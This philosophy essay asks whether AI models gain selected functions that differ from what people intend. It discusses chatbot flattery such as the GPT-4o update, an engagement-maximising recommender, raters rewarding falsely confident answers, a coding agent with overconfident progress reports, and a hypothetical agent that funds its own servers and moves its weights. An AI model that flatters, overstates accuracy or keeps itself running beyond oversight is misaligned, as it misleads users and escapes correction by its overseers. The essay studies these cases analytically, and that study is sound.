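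There is a case for saying that the selection was really for revenue. Once we know how much a variant earned, learning that it was accurate tells us nothing more about how many descendants it had:

*P*(descendants | revenue, accuracy) = *P*(descendants | revenue).

In that sense, revenue is the immediate cause of the copying. But companies keep making nearly any product, whether a dinner plate or a chatbot, because it earns revenue. Revenue alone therefore doesn't explain what this model did that its rivals didn't. The same is true of biological traits. Pumping blood was selected only because it helped animals leave offspring, but "it helps the animal leave offspring" is not a satisfactory account of what hearts are for.

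"It answers correctly" is specific, but in the example it accounts for only a small part of the difference between the variants. "It pleases users" is broader and covers what flattery and accuracy have in common, but it is still narrow enough to distinguish a chatbot from a product that people buy only because the law requires it. I would give both the broad and the narrow descriptions and say how much each explains, rather than look for a single correct level. This leaves open whether any of these effects is a function that conflicts with what people intend.

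The descriptions stay compatible only as long as each effect comes about through the next. The April 2025 update pleased many users without helping them, so "it pleases users" was true of what the A/B test favoured, while "it answers correctly" was a poor guess. A model can also earn money without pleasing users. A company that makes its money from advertisements might find that a long-winded chatbot leaves room for more of them. If users grumble but don't leave, and the company trains its next model on the long answers, it is selecting for revenue and for the length that brings it in, but not for pleasing users.

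## Whether a model's function can differ from what people intend

A chatbot that earns advertising revenue by being long-winded spreads because of something its users dislike, though the company that runs it is happy with the result. It may also be possible for a model to be for something that nobody intends at all. An argument for such conclusions has four premises:

1. Some AI models belong to families whose later members copy earlier ones.
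2. Some of these models spread because of an effect that earlier members had.
3. An effect that explains copying in this way is a proper function of the later models.
4. In some cases, this effect is not what people intend.

If all four premises are true, an AI model can have a proper function that differs from what people intend. This argument applies Millikan's and Preston's ideas to a case neither of them discussed. Fine-tuning and distillation support the first premise. The second is less certain for commercial models, though the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that such selection is possible. It is harder to say whether a history of copying determines what a model is supposed to do, and whose intentions count as "what people intend".

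### A diagnostic AI that misses tumours

If "proper function" just means Millikan's direct proper function, the third premise is true by definition. But someone could accept her definition as a piece of theory and still doubt that it captures what an AI model is supposed to do. The philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) come closest to defending the premise for AI in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*.

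Simion and Kelp want to know what makes an AI trustworthy. Companies and governments have published lists of the features it needs, such as safety, fairness and explainability, but a list doesn't explain why those features belong on it. They answer that something is trustworthy to the extent that it has a strong disposition to fulfil its obligations, and that an AI's obligations come from its functions.

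On their view, artifacts primarily have design functions, even if they never work, as with failed inventions. An artifact can also acquire an *etiological function*, which is close to Millikan's direct proper function, through a history of success that benefits people. Cutting, for example, is both the design function and the etiological function of a knife.

Suppose an AI for diagnosing cancer is designed in a way that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours, or includes an instruction from its designer that makes it crash whenever it encounters one. In both cases the AI works exactly as designed, yet it seems less trustworthy than an ordinary diagnostic AI. Simion and Kelp think the history of cancer-diagnosing AIs explains why. On their view, such AIs continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that can't do so is malfunctioning, whatever its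 designer intended. A design plan for cancer-diagnosing AIs in general can't explain the difference, because only particular products and types of product have design plans.

This is a good example of a function that differs from a designer's intention. It doesn't show that a function can differ from what most people intend, because doctors, patients and nearly all other designers intend these AIs to find tumours, and a theory based on their intentions would assign the same function. The conclusion also depends on which kind we put the AI in. If a hospital had ordered a defective one to check whether its radiologists notice mistakes, the AI would be more like the soft-metal screwdriver made as a stage prop, and missing tumours would be part of its function.

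Simion and Kelp also claim that when the two kinds of norm conflict, the etiological ones override the design ones, and later designs tend to incorporate them. They argue that what matters most about a thing with a function is that it fulfils its function reliably. If people discover a more reliable way to do the job, designers will adopt it. Millikan, by contrast, doesn't rank direct functions above derived ones.

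Their reason is convincing when the designer intends the same job that the model's ancestors were copied for, and has merely chosen a poor way of doing it. It is less convincing when the two jobs differ. Suppose a designer wants an assistant to give accurate answers, but developers copied its ancestors because those ancestors flattered people. Even if we agree that the assistant should reliably fulfil its function, we still have to decide which function to put first. If the etiological norm overrides the designer's intention, a later version that stops flattering people is malfunctioning, however accurate it is. Designers also don't always follow the selection history. OpenAI, for instance, tried to train the flattery out of GPT-4o.

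Simion and Kelp could limit this result, because they say that an AI's etiological function depends on the benefit it brings, a condition that Millikan's definition lacks. Flattery that harms people might then never become an etiological function. But Simion and Kelp would have to say who must benefit, since flattery can benefit a company while harming its customers.

### A recommender that keeps people watching

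Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, discusses a real case of this kind, YouTube's recommender system, which suggests which video to watch next. Carter says the company has optimised it to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue. The system favours the video most likely to hold a viewer's attention, even when another video better matches their interests. Researchers think this is partly why YouTube has recommended conspiracy videos out of proportion to what viewers were searching for.

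If the recommender's etiological function is to keep people watching, then a recommender that does this perfectly is perfectly trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. Carter thinks that can't be right. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only functions that involve representing something accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But then they couldn't distinguish the recommender from AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system for writing programs, because Carter takes AlphaCode's function to be producing useful code rather than representing anything.

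The philosopher Rune Nyrup makes the same complaint about the recommender. According to Kelp and Simion's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), he proposes that an AI's obligations come instead from the norms that should govern the social practices in which it plays a human-like role. Kelp and Simion reply that factory machines have taken over human roles too, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to those machines.

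Kelp and Simion accept most of what their critics say about the recommender. They think it is trustworthy for keeping people watching but not for preventing conspiracy theories, which is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. The recommender's effects may give us moral reasons to modify it or stop using it, but these are norms for us rather than for the recommender.

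This seems right about functions, since a thing can have a bad function. It is less satisfying about trust, because YouTube may have good reason to trust a system that its viewers should be wary of, just as the boss can trust a gang member whose victims should not trust him.

Carter also moves rather quickly from what engineers optimise a system to do to its etiological function. He says that the early-2023 version of ChatGPT didn't have the function of representing facts, because its training favoured fluency over accuracy where the two conflicted. Even if the training did favour fluency in those cases, people may have kept using such models, and companies may have kept developing them, largely because so many of their answers were correct. To find the function of a lineage, we need to know why people kept its members, and the training objective is only part of the evidence.

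### Whether functions create obligations

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi doubts that a function obliges an AI to do anything. He imagines that a bioengineer creates a woman determined to spend her life navigating vehicles, and that she survives because she is good at it. Her origins and history match those of the AI in a satellite navigation system, yet she has no obligation to navigate.

Choi considers how Simion and Kelp might fill the gap. A positive attitude towards navigating well may make it rational for the AI to navigate, but doesn't make it obligatory. One of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence, and an AI under such a law might have to do its job to survive. But this doesn't explain why the AI must protect its existence, and an AI that would survive even if it did its job badly would have no obligation to do it well.

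Kelp and Simion reply that functions don't create an unconditional obligation. A GPS that nobody installs, or that sits in a car nobody drives, does nothing wrong by failing to guide anyone. A GPS should guide people to their destinations when it is working normally and in normal conditions. This makes the norm more precise but doesn't answer Choi, because his navigator could be in normal conditions and still be free to give up navigating for gardening.

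The argument would be better without the word "obligation". The third premise needs only a standard for malfunction, like the one that applies to the landmine. If flattering people turned out to be a proper function of some model, its developer would have no duty to let the model keep flattering them.

### Deployment functions

Iwan Williams (2026), in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, argues that *deployment functions* determine what a model's internal states represent. An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developer trained it to predict the next token. Williams rejects the view, which Goldstein and Levinstein and others defend, that the functions that determine representation come from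 the model's history.

This definition doesn't apply directly to the parts of a model, because engineers usually don't know what the parts do and so can't intend them to do it. Williams therefore proposes that a part has the function of doing *F* if it contributes to the whole system's deployment function by doing *F*. His example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on Williams's view the minerals had the function of forming those structures.

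Unlike Cummins's system functions, deployment functions allow for malfunction, because the system is supposed to do what people deploy it for. They also allow for misrepresentation, which happens when an internal state fails to carry the information that the system's task requires. Etiological functions allow for both too, but Williams thinks they are less relevant to researchers who study the insides of models. These researchers mostly want to know how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people now use it for, whatever roles training may have given those parts.

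Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states functions. But in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 book of conference abstracts, Coelho Mollo says it is unclear whether training counts as genuine learning, or at least as the kind that can give a state the function of representing something. This is a reason for caution about parts of a model, but it has less bearing on the third premise, which concerns whole models and the choices people make between them.

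Roman concrete doesn't help us decide between deployment functions and historical ones. Suppose that Roman builders kept using a recipe because earlier sea walls made with it had lasted. The tough mineral structures then help to explain why builders kept making concrete that contained them, so a historical account gives the minerals the same function, just as Griffiths's does for the shape that balances a tool. The two accounts differ on the first batch of concrete, which had an intended use but no history, and on effects that have the right history but serve nobody's purpose.

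History is also more relevant to researchers than Williams suggests. He says one of their aims is to predict how models will fail. If a model praises a bad poem after its user has asked for honest criticism, it has failed to do what the user deployed it for. But the user's purpose doesn't explain why the model erred towards praise rather than excessive harshness. A history in which people kept the models that praised them might explain this.

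Deployment functions also have the problem that Preston found in other theories based on intention. Since any use counts, one person who uses a chatbot to write insults gives it the function of writing insults, and a polite refusal then looks like a malfunction. Williams could make the function relative to a particular deployment, so that the chatbot fails for this user and works properly for the company. That is reasonable, but the model then has as many functions as it has users. The historical account at least gives a reason to treat some of those functions as more important than others, because only some uses explain why the model exists.

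### Whose intentions the function differs from

The fourth premise is easy to defend if "people" means a single user. Someone might ask a chatbot to choose lottery numbers, but that use probably played no part in the chatbot's history, just as pressing tofu probably played no part in the history of plates.

A function can also differ from what all the users want. YouTube's viewers may want to learn how to fix a tap or to relax for ten minutes, but presumably few open the site to stay longer than they meant to. YouTube wants them to stay, so here the designer's intention matches the selection history.

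In other cases, the users' intentions agree with the history and the developer's don't. Suppose a company sells an assistant for writing business letters and tracks only how many subscribers renew. Most renew because the assistant writes good bedtime stories, and the company bases each new version on the one with the most renewals. Storytelling would then help explain why the later versions exist, though nobody at the company has ever thought of that use. Williams would also count storytelling as a function, because people use the assistant for it.

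The strongest version of the premise requires an effect that explains the copying even though no user, developer or tester intends it. Artiga thinks the totem pole has such an effect, a latent function. An AI model could have one too. Suppose a developer has two variants that give the same answers to 100 difficult questions, 70 of them correct. One admits when it is unsure, while the other always sounds certain. The developer asks raters to choose the more accurate answer to each question. They can't check the facts, and they choose the confident variant 80 times. The developer keeps that variant, trains the next model on its answers, and repeats the process for several generations.

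The confident variant won because its tone made its answers *seem* more accurate. Accuracy itself can't explain the win, because both variants gave the same answers. On Millikan's definition, making answers seem accurate, whether or not they are, would plausibly be a direct function of the tone. Yet the raters meant to reward accuracy, the developer meant to select for it, and the customers want it. Griffiths's pigeon breeders make a similar mistake about long tails.

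A defender of intention can answer that the developer did intend the result in a general way, because it intended to keep whatever the raters preferred. But a shopkeeper who tells a supplier to send more of whatever sold best last week intends to stock the best-selling item, and may have no idea that it is a sour green sweet. The developer likewise intends to make the model that raters prefer without intending to make one that sounds surer than it should. This general intention does give the model a derived function, which is to be what raters prefer. To find out what that amounts to, though, we have to look at the history of what the raters actually responded to.

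The fourth premise therefore depends on how specifically we describe the effect. Somebody usually intends the effect if we describe it broadly enough, for example as "what sells", but a more specific description may pick out something nobody has thought of.

An unintended effect may also not stay unintended for long. Once the developer notices the misleading tone, it can train the tone out, which ends the copying, or keep it because it sells, in which case the developer now intends it. Some cases are less clear. People may keep their subscriptions to a chatbot because they have become attached to it, although none of them signed up in order to become attached. If the developer learns this and changes nothing, it may say that it only wants the renewals. That could be strictly true, but it is a weak defence, because the developer knows that the attachment leads to the renewals.

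### Whether a market only adds up users' purposes

If customers choose models for their own reasons, the market's selection may just combine those reasons. The model that spreads most would be the one that serves the most purposes, and it would have spread because it did what users intended. This account fits the glazed plates that people buy to put under plants, and it fits AI models when their users pay for them, know what they want and can tell whether they are getting it. But advertisers may pay for a free chatbot, a hospital chooses software that affects its patients, and the raters in the example above couldn't check the answers.

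Even when all the users know what they want, combining their preferences can favour something none of them was looking for. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want formal answers, half want playful ones, and the company keeps whichever variant gets the highest average rating out of ten.

| | Formal variant | Playful variant | Bland variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who want formality | 9 | 2 | 6 |
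| Users who want playfulness | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Average rating | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

The bland variant wins, though it is nobody's favourite. If later models copy its tone as a result, blandness will have spread because it annoys few people. Every user's wishes contributed to this, though none of them wished for blandness. If the company had offered a choice between formal and playful settings, the same users with the same wishes would have kept both and dropped the bland one. So the outcome depends on the selection procedure as well as on what users want.

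*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on how AI systems could represent things, suggests that an AI's purpose could come from its designers' intentions, from whatever counts as survival for an AI, or from the goal of the people and the AI taken together as one system. The book doesn't choose between these options. The joint system fits the bland chatbot, because blandness keeps two groups of users on one service. But we would still need to know what makes keeping both groups the system's goal. If it is the goal because people want it, or because services of this kind have lasted by doing it, then the explanation again depends on intentions or history.

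### A model for doing what its user asks

Unlike a plate, a general-purpose chatbot is used for thousands of tasks, most of which nobody listed in advance. We can describe its function using Millikan's idea of a relational function, like that of the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to any background. Suppose that earlier chatbots spread because they did whatever their users asked. Doing what the current user asks would then be a relational function of later ones. When a woman asks for help with a Spanish verb, the chatbot would have the adapted function of helping her with that verb, and its answer would have the derived function of doing so. Millikan didn't discuss such models, so this is again an extension of her account.

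On this reading, the user's intention matters because of the model's history, so the two don't compete. This reading also suggests an answer to Preston's question about why a passing use would give a thing a function. Driving in a nail with a shoe doesn't give the shoe the function of hammering, because shoes didn't spread by doing whatever their owners wanted. But a chatbot can have the function of teaching a Spanish verb for an afternoon, because the earlier models it descends from spread roughly by doing what their users wanted.

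The function can't simply be to do whatever the user asks, since developers also keep models that refuse certain requests and try to drop those that exceed their instructions. At best, the function is to do what the user asks within certain limits. A chatbot that refuses to help somebody build a bomb is then not malfunctioning, which is an advantage over the broadest reading of deployment functions.

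It is uncertain whether earlier models were copied because they did what people asked or because they won people's approval. If they were copied for doing what people asked, a chatbot is supposed to criticise a poem when its author asks for honest criticism. If they were copied for winning approval, it is supposed to say whatever the author will approve of, which may be that the poem is wonderful. People usually approve of getting what they asked for, so both explanations imply the same response to most requests. We can tell them apart only by looking at requests like the poet's, where doing what was asked may not win approval.

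Which relation we find may also depend on which rivals we compare. Older programs typically did one job each, and chatbots beat them by responding to almost any request. Between two recent chatbots that follow requests equally well, approval is more likely to decide which one succeeds. Millikan allows a thing to have several functions, so a chatbot could have the functions of following requests and winning approval, and be unable to perform both for the poet. On the relational reading, then, the user's intention is again part of most of what a chatbot does, but the chatbot can also have another function that conflicts with that intention.

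### Flattery, engagement and correct answers

Flattery is the most plausible example of a function that conflicts with what people intend, except in the case of people who openly want a chatbot to flatter them. The GPT-4o episode shows how such a function could begin, but a function requires a history of copying, and the episode involved only one launch. If a lineage did acquire that function, a successor that didn't flatter users would fail at something that had helped its ancestors spread, but it would do better at what its developer intended. Under Simion and Kelp's ranking, the failure would matter more than the improvement. That is a good reason to reject the ranking, but not to deny that flattery could be a function.

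Whether a company intends its model to keep people engaged depends largely on how the company makes money. A company that sells advertising and sets targets for viewing time intends to keep people watching, so if its model's function is to keep them engaged, that function differs only from what users want. A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason to want long conversations, because each answer costs it money. But if spending more time with a chatbot makes people more likely to renew, and the company keeps the variants with the most renewals, a tendency to hold people's attention could spread without anyone at the company intending it.

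Selection is most likely to favour correct answers, as developers intend, when somebody checks them. A developer can run code to see whether it works. Carter discusses AI systems that predict from the appearance of a bladder tumour whether the cancer is likely to spread. Doctors can compare these predictions with what later happens to the patient, and Carter says that the systems' accuracy explains why people continue to use and refine them. When nobody can check an answer, selection can favour it only for seeming correct. A single model's functions could therefore include writing code that works and giving medical explanations that sound right, even though its developer wanted correct answers in both cases.

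## Whether a proper function is a purpose of the model's own

Suppose a lineage of chatbots has acquired the function of making its answers seem accurate, though nobody intended this. Even if we call this a purpose of the models' own, it doesn't follow that they want to seem accurate, or that seeming accurate is good for them. The word "proper" may encourage that inference. Millikan (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, explains that by a thing's "proper" functions she meant its "own" functions. But turning screws is a screwdriver's own function in that sense, and a screwdriver doesn't want anything.

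### What a screwdriver lacks

A screwdriver is *for* something, but it doesn't pursue a goal. Pursuing a goal involves at least adjusting what one does to bring about some outcome. If the blade slips, a woman who wants the screw out will press harder or fetch another tool, while the screwdriver makes no adjustment.

Something *has an interest* if some things are good or bad for it. Moosavi uses the term in this minimal sense in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. It doesn't require a mind, so a tree might have an interest in getting water. When people say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, Moosavi thinks they typically mean that it is good for the knife's functioning, not for the knife itself. Similarly, rust makes a screwdriver work less well, which is bad for its owner.

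To *benefit* is to have an interest served. A tree in a drought has an interest in water, but that interest isn't served. When a screwdriver works, the person whose door no longer hangs loose benefits.

An agent can also have a goal that is against its interests. A smoker who searches the house for a cigarette is pursuing a goal, though finding one would be bad for him. So even if a model pursued a goal, reaching it might not benefit the model.

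Unlike a screwdriver, some AI systems pursue goals, at least in a thin sense. A coding agent, for example, runs a test, sees it fail and tries a different fix. But its goal may differ from its proper function. The agent may be trying to produce a working program, while its developer kept copying earlier versions of it because their progress reports sounded confident.

A model could also have the function of winning approval without pursuing approval. Imagine two chatbots that both praise their users, and whose ancestors spread because people liked the praise. When a new user finds praise irritating, one chatbot keeps praising them because it has only a habit of praising people. The other becomes blunt because this user approves of bluntness. Only the second seems to be pursuing approval, yet the two could have the same history of selection. To tell them apart, we would have to test how each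 behaves when praise stops winning approval.

### Millikan on blinking and intending

In her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning*, Millikan claims that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between biological and intentional purposes. According to Raiskums's (2005) review of the book, she begins with the example of someone trying not to blink. The conscious intention is a purpose of the whole person, while the blink reflex has a purpose at a lower level. These purposes conflict, but Millikan argues that both are natural because both come from some form of selection.

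*Varieties of Purposive Behavior* (Millikan, 2021) describes intentional purposes as biological purposes that an animal achieves by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. A blink has the biological purpose of keeping sand out of the eye, but neither the eye nor the animal has to represent that goal.

Learning can also give behaviour a purpose that nobody has in mind. In Millikan's example, you smile whenever I blink, and your smiles condition me to blink more. My blinking then has the biological purpose of making you smile, even though no thought of that purpose, conscious or unconscious, causes me to blink.

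If we extend Millikan's example to a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, the chatbot's flattery could have the function of getting a thumbs-up even if nothing inside the model represents approval. On her view, that function would be a purpose, but not yet an intentional one.

Millikan also describes cases between a reflex and a human intention. A honeybee's dance maps the location of nectar, and other bees respond by flying there. The dance is a representation, but it isn't a thought, because it is outside the bees. If a single animal contained the map, the mechanism that made it and the mechanism that acted on it, Millikan would count this as primitive cognition. It would still be much simpler than human thought, because a map like the dance doesn't separate a fact (where the nectar is) from an instruction (where to go). A person can believe that a shop is open without wanting to go there,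 and can combine beliefs and desires in new ways to decide what to do.

By these standards, an inner state that tracked a user's annoyance and directly made the next answer more soothing would be a little like the bee's dance. A model would come closer to having a human-like intention if it represented approval as an outcome and used this together with information about different users to choose between praise and bluntness. Researchers would have to look for such states inside the model, as they did for the Othello board, because they couldn't find them in records of which models people kept.

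### Smith's reply

Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, argues that there are interesting distinctions to draw after all. Her argument depends on the difference between proximate and ultimate explanations in biology. A proximate explanation describes the causes at work in an organism now, and an ultimate explanation describes why a trait evolved. For a bird that flies south, the proximate explanation is that shorter days change its hormones, and the ultimate explanation is that its ancestors survived more winters by flying south.

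Smith finds it plausible that both intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them have proper functions, but she denies that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions. She calls an agent's intentions proximately purposeful and the neural mechanisms ultimately purposeful, and she thinks proximate purpose doesn't reduce to ultimate purpose, even if we accept Millikan's derived functions.

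When a man goes out to buy birthday candles, his intention guides him during the trip, and he turns back when he notices that he has forgotten his wallet. Human evolution helps to explain why he can form such intentions, but not why he wants candles today. Millikan can reply that the intention has an equally specific derived function, which is to get the man candles. This answers the worry that evolutionary purposes are too general. It doesn't obviously answer Smith, because we can describe how the intention guides the man without mentioning his ancestors.

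Whether Smith or Millikan is right, we can't conclude that a model intends to win approval just because its ancestors were successful at winning it. On Smith's view, a lineage's history could give a model at most an ultimate purpose, and we would need separate evidence of anything like an intention. Millikan's view would allow that history to give the model a purpose in the same basic sense that people have purposes, but calling it intentional would still require evidence of inner representations.

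### Dogs, grapes and bacteria

Function and interest seem easy to distinguish in a screwdriver, which has a function but no plausible interests. The distinction is harder to draw for organisms that people have bred or built, because some of their traits result from human choices, but things can also go well or badly for them.

Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, uses the term "bio-artifacts" for organisms that people have shaped through artificial selection. She uses them to connect the functions of organs with those of tools. Breeders choose which animals will mate, and often plan the changes they want, but Eaton thinks this only speeds up selection and that artificial selection differs from natural selection only in degree.

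Eaton's main example is the Basset Hound. People bred it to track small game, and its long ears helped trap scent. Few Bassets in the United States hunt now, but breeders still select for long ears because people find them cute. In her view, the ears therefore have a new proper function, even though their shape is the same.

Eaton also mentions that the ears' length reduces air circulation and makes them prone to infection. So the ears have a function, but they are bad for the dog. They spread because of what people wanted, first from a hunting dog and then from a pet, and the dog's interest in healthy ears does not come from those wants.

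Artiga doubts that there is a hard line between biological and artifact functions, partly because people have directed the evolution of roses for centuries. He cites the anthropologist Dan Sperber on domesticated species in general. Sperber's 2007 essay takes its title from seedless grapes, which are a good case to analyse in Millikan's terms. Wild grapes attract animals that eat the fruit and spread the seeds. A seedless vine can't reproduce that way, but growers plant cuttings from it because people like grapes without pips. Seedlessness would normally be disastrous for reproduction, but here it has helped the vine to spread. Being pleasant to eat is a direct function of the seedless fruit under Millikan's definition, whether we classify the vine as an organism or an artifact.

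A cutting is a genetic copy of its parent, so a vineyard of cuttings is rather like a set of servers running the same weights. The important difference is that a vine keeps itself alive by taking up water, growing new leaves and closing its wounds, while a weight file does nothing to keep itself in existence.

Synthetic organisms are even closer to engineered products. *The nature of proper functions in the products of synthetic biology* (Goldraij, 2024) discusses the bacterium JCVI-syn1.0. Its makers started from a digital record of a natural bacterium's genome, about 1.1 million pairs of DNA letters long. They synthesised short stretches of DNA, joined them, and put the result into a cell of a related species, replacing that cell's own genome. The new cell maintained itself and reproduced, and it was essentially indistinguishable from the natural bacterium.

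Sune Holm argues that organisms built like this have no natural evolutionary history, and so can't have proper functions in Millikan's sense. Goldraij replies that the synthetic genome counts as a copy under Millikan's test, because a changed letter in the digital record would have produced a changed letter in the new DNA. The genes therefore keep the direct functions for which natural selection spread their ancestors. They also have derived functions, because the makers intended them to do what the natural genes do. The bacterium as a whole has a derived function too, because the makers intended to create a cell controlled by a synthetic genome.

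Holm also objects to the view that designers' intentions determine functions. If they did, he argues, a piece of cardboard could have the function of turning carbon dioxide into methane if its designer intended it to. Goldraij answers that a designer's intention counts only if it rests on relevant knowledge and the designer more or less succeeds in carrying it out. This excludes the cardboard, but it may exclude too much, since Christopher Robin's train brake would no longer count as a brake.

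### Whose benefit explains the copying

Model lineages could acquire functions in a similar way to these organisms, since developers choose among variants much as breeders do. Goldraij thinks crops engineered to resist herbicides and insects have gained direct functions through about three decades of repeated design and use. In a model, unlike in the synthetic genes, a direct function could conflict with a derived one.

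But the copying has a different explanation. A basset hound's heart has a function because hearts kept the dog's ancestors alive, whereas its ears have their present function because people like how they look. Nearly every trait of a commercial chatbot is like the ears. Its tone, knowledge and willingness to follow instructions spread, if they did, because they satisfied users, raters or the company, not because they were good for earlier models.

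Some users' attachment to GPT-4o helped keep it in use, but this doesn't necessarily make the model an exception, because an effect can keep a thing where it is without benefiting it. Moosavi cites the philosopher Mark Bedau's example of a stick that floats down a river, meets a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick sustains the backwash that holds it in place, but gains nothing from being held.

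### Basl and Sandler's argument

Some environmental ethicists think there is a shorter route from functions to interests. They want to explain how something can be good for a tree, which feels nothing, and they appeal to the fact that its parts have functions. Roots are for absorbing water, so water is good for the tree. The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that if functions come from selection, this reasoning applies to artifacts as well. Drawing on Moosavi's account of their work, we can set out the argument like this:

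1. An organism has an end *E* if there was selection for *E* among its individual ancestors.
2. Whatever promotes one of its ends is good for it, and whatever frustrates one is bad for it.
3. Artifacts have ends in the same way, because people select them and their parts for what they do. A chef's knife, for instance, has a curved blade so that it can rock back and forth.
4. So artifacts also have interests of their own.

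It is surprisingly hard to keep this argument from applying to the knife. Gary Varner proposes that only natural selection gives a thing interests. But then synthetic organisms would have none, and it is unclear why the kind of selection should matter. Bedau also argues that simple replicating crystals in clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, and nobody thinks they have interests.

Paul Taylor proposed that a machine's goals derive from ours, while an organism's are its own. Basl and Sandler reply that "derive" could mean two things, and that neither shows the machine's goals aren't its own. It could mean that people made the thing for their own use, but people also breed sheep for their own use, and a broken leg is still bad for a sheep. Or it could mean that we can't explain the thing's ends without mentioning somebody else's intentions, but that is also true of a woman whose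 parents steered her towards music, and her musical ambition is still her own.

### Accepting the conclusion or rejecting it

Basl accepts that artifacts have interests. In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, he describes what he calls a "central dogma" of environmental ethics, that organisms have interests that deserve moral consideration and artifacts don't. He thinks synthetic biology puts pressure on this dogma. He also thinks interests of this kind generally have no moral weight, whether they belong to a toaster or a tree. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy the artifacts around her, and thinks she has no obligation to spare them. Moosavi agrees that she has no obligation but points out that the artifacts may have no interests, which would explain the example equally well.

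In a 2014 article on machines, Basl gave two reasons not to worry about their interests: we normally use machines for their intended function, and our psychological interests always take precedence over theirs. Moosavi finds neither reason convincing, because we sometimes use machines for other purposes, and it isn't clear why even our weakest whims should come first.

The first reason is especially weak for these AI models. If a lineage of models had acquired the function of flattering people, Basl's definitions would seem to give its members an interest in flattering. A developer who trained the flattery out would respect the intended function but frustrate the selected one. Basl could still say that frustrating it has no moral importance, but he could no longer say that we already treat the model as its interests require.

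Other philosophers, including Joel Feinberg and Steve Sapontzis, think the conclusion about artifacts is so implausible that we should reject the argument that leads to it. In their view, if having a function gave a tree interests, it would give a knife interests too, and a knife has none.

AI models arguably make the reductio stronger. If a thing's history determined its ends, and its ends determined its interests, flattering people could be good for a trained model but neither good nor bad for an accidental duplicate with the same weights, even though both would give the same answers. Someone who already accepts that an accidental double's heart has no function might accept this too, but it is much easier to believe that two identical hearts differ in their history than in what is good for them.

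### Requiring a beneficiary

Moosavi accepts that functions are linked to interests but asks whose interests they are. The purpose of an exercise routine is to make somebody fitter, which benefits the person rather than the routine. Similarly, eyes are for seeing, but sight benefits their owner. Basl's definition assumes that whatever has an end also benefits from achieving it, which is plausible for a whole tree but not for its roots.

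Moosavi argues that saying something has a function presupposes that its working well is good for somebody or something. For artifacts, the beneficiary is human. Some functions of organisms make sense without any outside beneficiary, so the organism itself must benefit. A Merino sheep has both kinds of function. Its long wool is for making textiles, which benefits us, while its heart and legs serve the sheep.

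Moosavi's argument gives an intuitively better answer about chatbots, whose functions mostly serve users or companies. But Moosavi acknowledges that it depends on a controversial theory, on which we can't define functions without referring to what is good. Millikan and Basl define functions using only facts about history. Moosavi objects that a trait's past contribution to survival doesn't by itself make anything good for anyone.

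Moosavi's reasoning doesn't show that the model benefits from the misleading confident tone, even if the tone is bad for customers and, in the long run, for the developer. Inferring that the model may be the only beneficiary left combines two incompatible theories. Moosavi's view gives us no grounds for calling the effect a function unless we can identify someone who benefits, while Millikan's allows it to be a function without a beneficiary.

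### Self-maintenance

On the *organisational account*, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the living system that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which feeds the body's cells, including those of the heart. Since the account doesn't depend on ancestors, even an accidental double's heart could have the function of pumping. González de Prado and Saborido (2023) similarly argue that self-regulation, as well as selection, can be a source of biological purposes.

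On this account, a screwdriver has no purpose of its own because it doesn't maintain itself, which seems right. Present chatbots also appear to have none. Companies supply the electricity, replace the broken chips and decide whether to keep the weights, and a chatbot's answers contribute to this only through what people want. A company might be a self-maintaining system with the chatbot as one of its parts, but then the chatbot would resemble an animal's heart rather than the whole animal.

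The distinction might not hold for future systems. Suppose an AI agent sold its services, rented its own servers with the money and moved its weights whenever a machine failed. Earning money would then help to maintain the agent that earned it. This example extends the account, and the account's defenders could reasonably say that paying for its own servers is not enough. They already require a system to have distinct parts that each contribute to the whole and depend on the activity of the whole, because otherwise flames and hurricanes might count.

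Garson argues that even these stricter conditions are still too permissive. In his example, which Moosavi reports, a panic attack makes a woman afraid of having another. She watches her body for warning signs, misreads them and panics again. She also avoids the places where attacks have happened, so she never learns that they are safe. Each part of the disorder helps to sustain the whole, but doctors regard the whole as a dysfunction, and the disorder doesn't benefit from its own persistence. The self-supporting agent could therefore have functions on this account even if nothing was good for it.

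Consciousness would be a different basis for interests. If an AI model could suffer, some things would plausibly be bad for it, however it came to exist. Many philosophers think that *moral standing*, which is mattering morally for one's own sake, requires consciousness, though Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that a growing number disagree. We couldn't work out what was good for a conscious model from why developers had copied its ancestors. A chatbot that suffered whenever it flattered somebody could still belong to a lineage that spread by flattery, just as a Basset's ears can become painfully infected even though people bred it for them.
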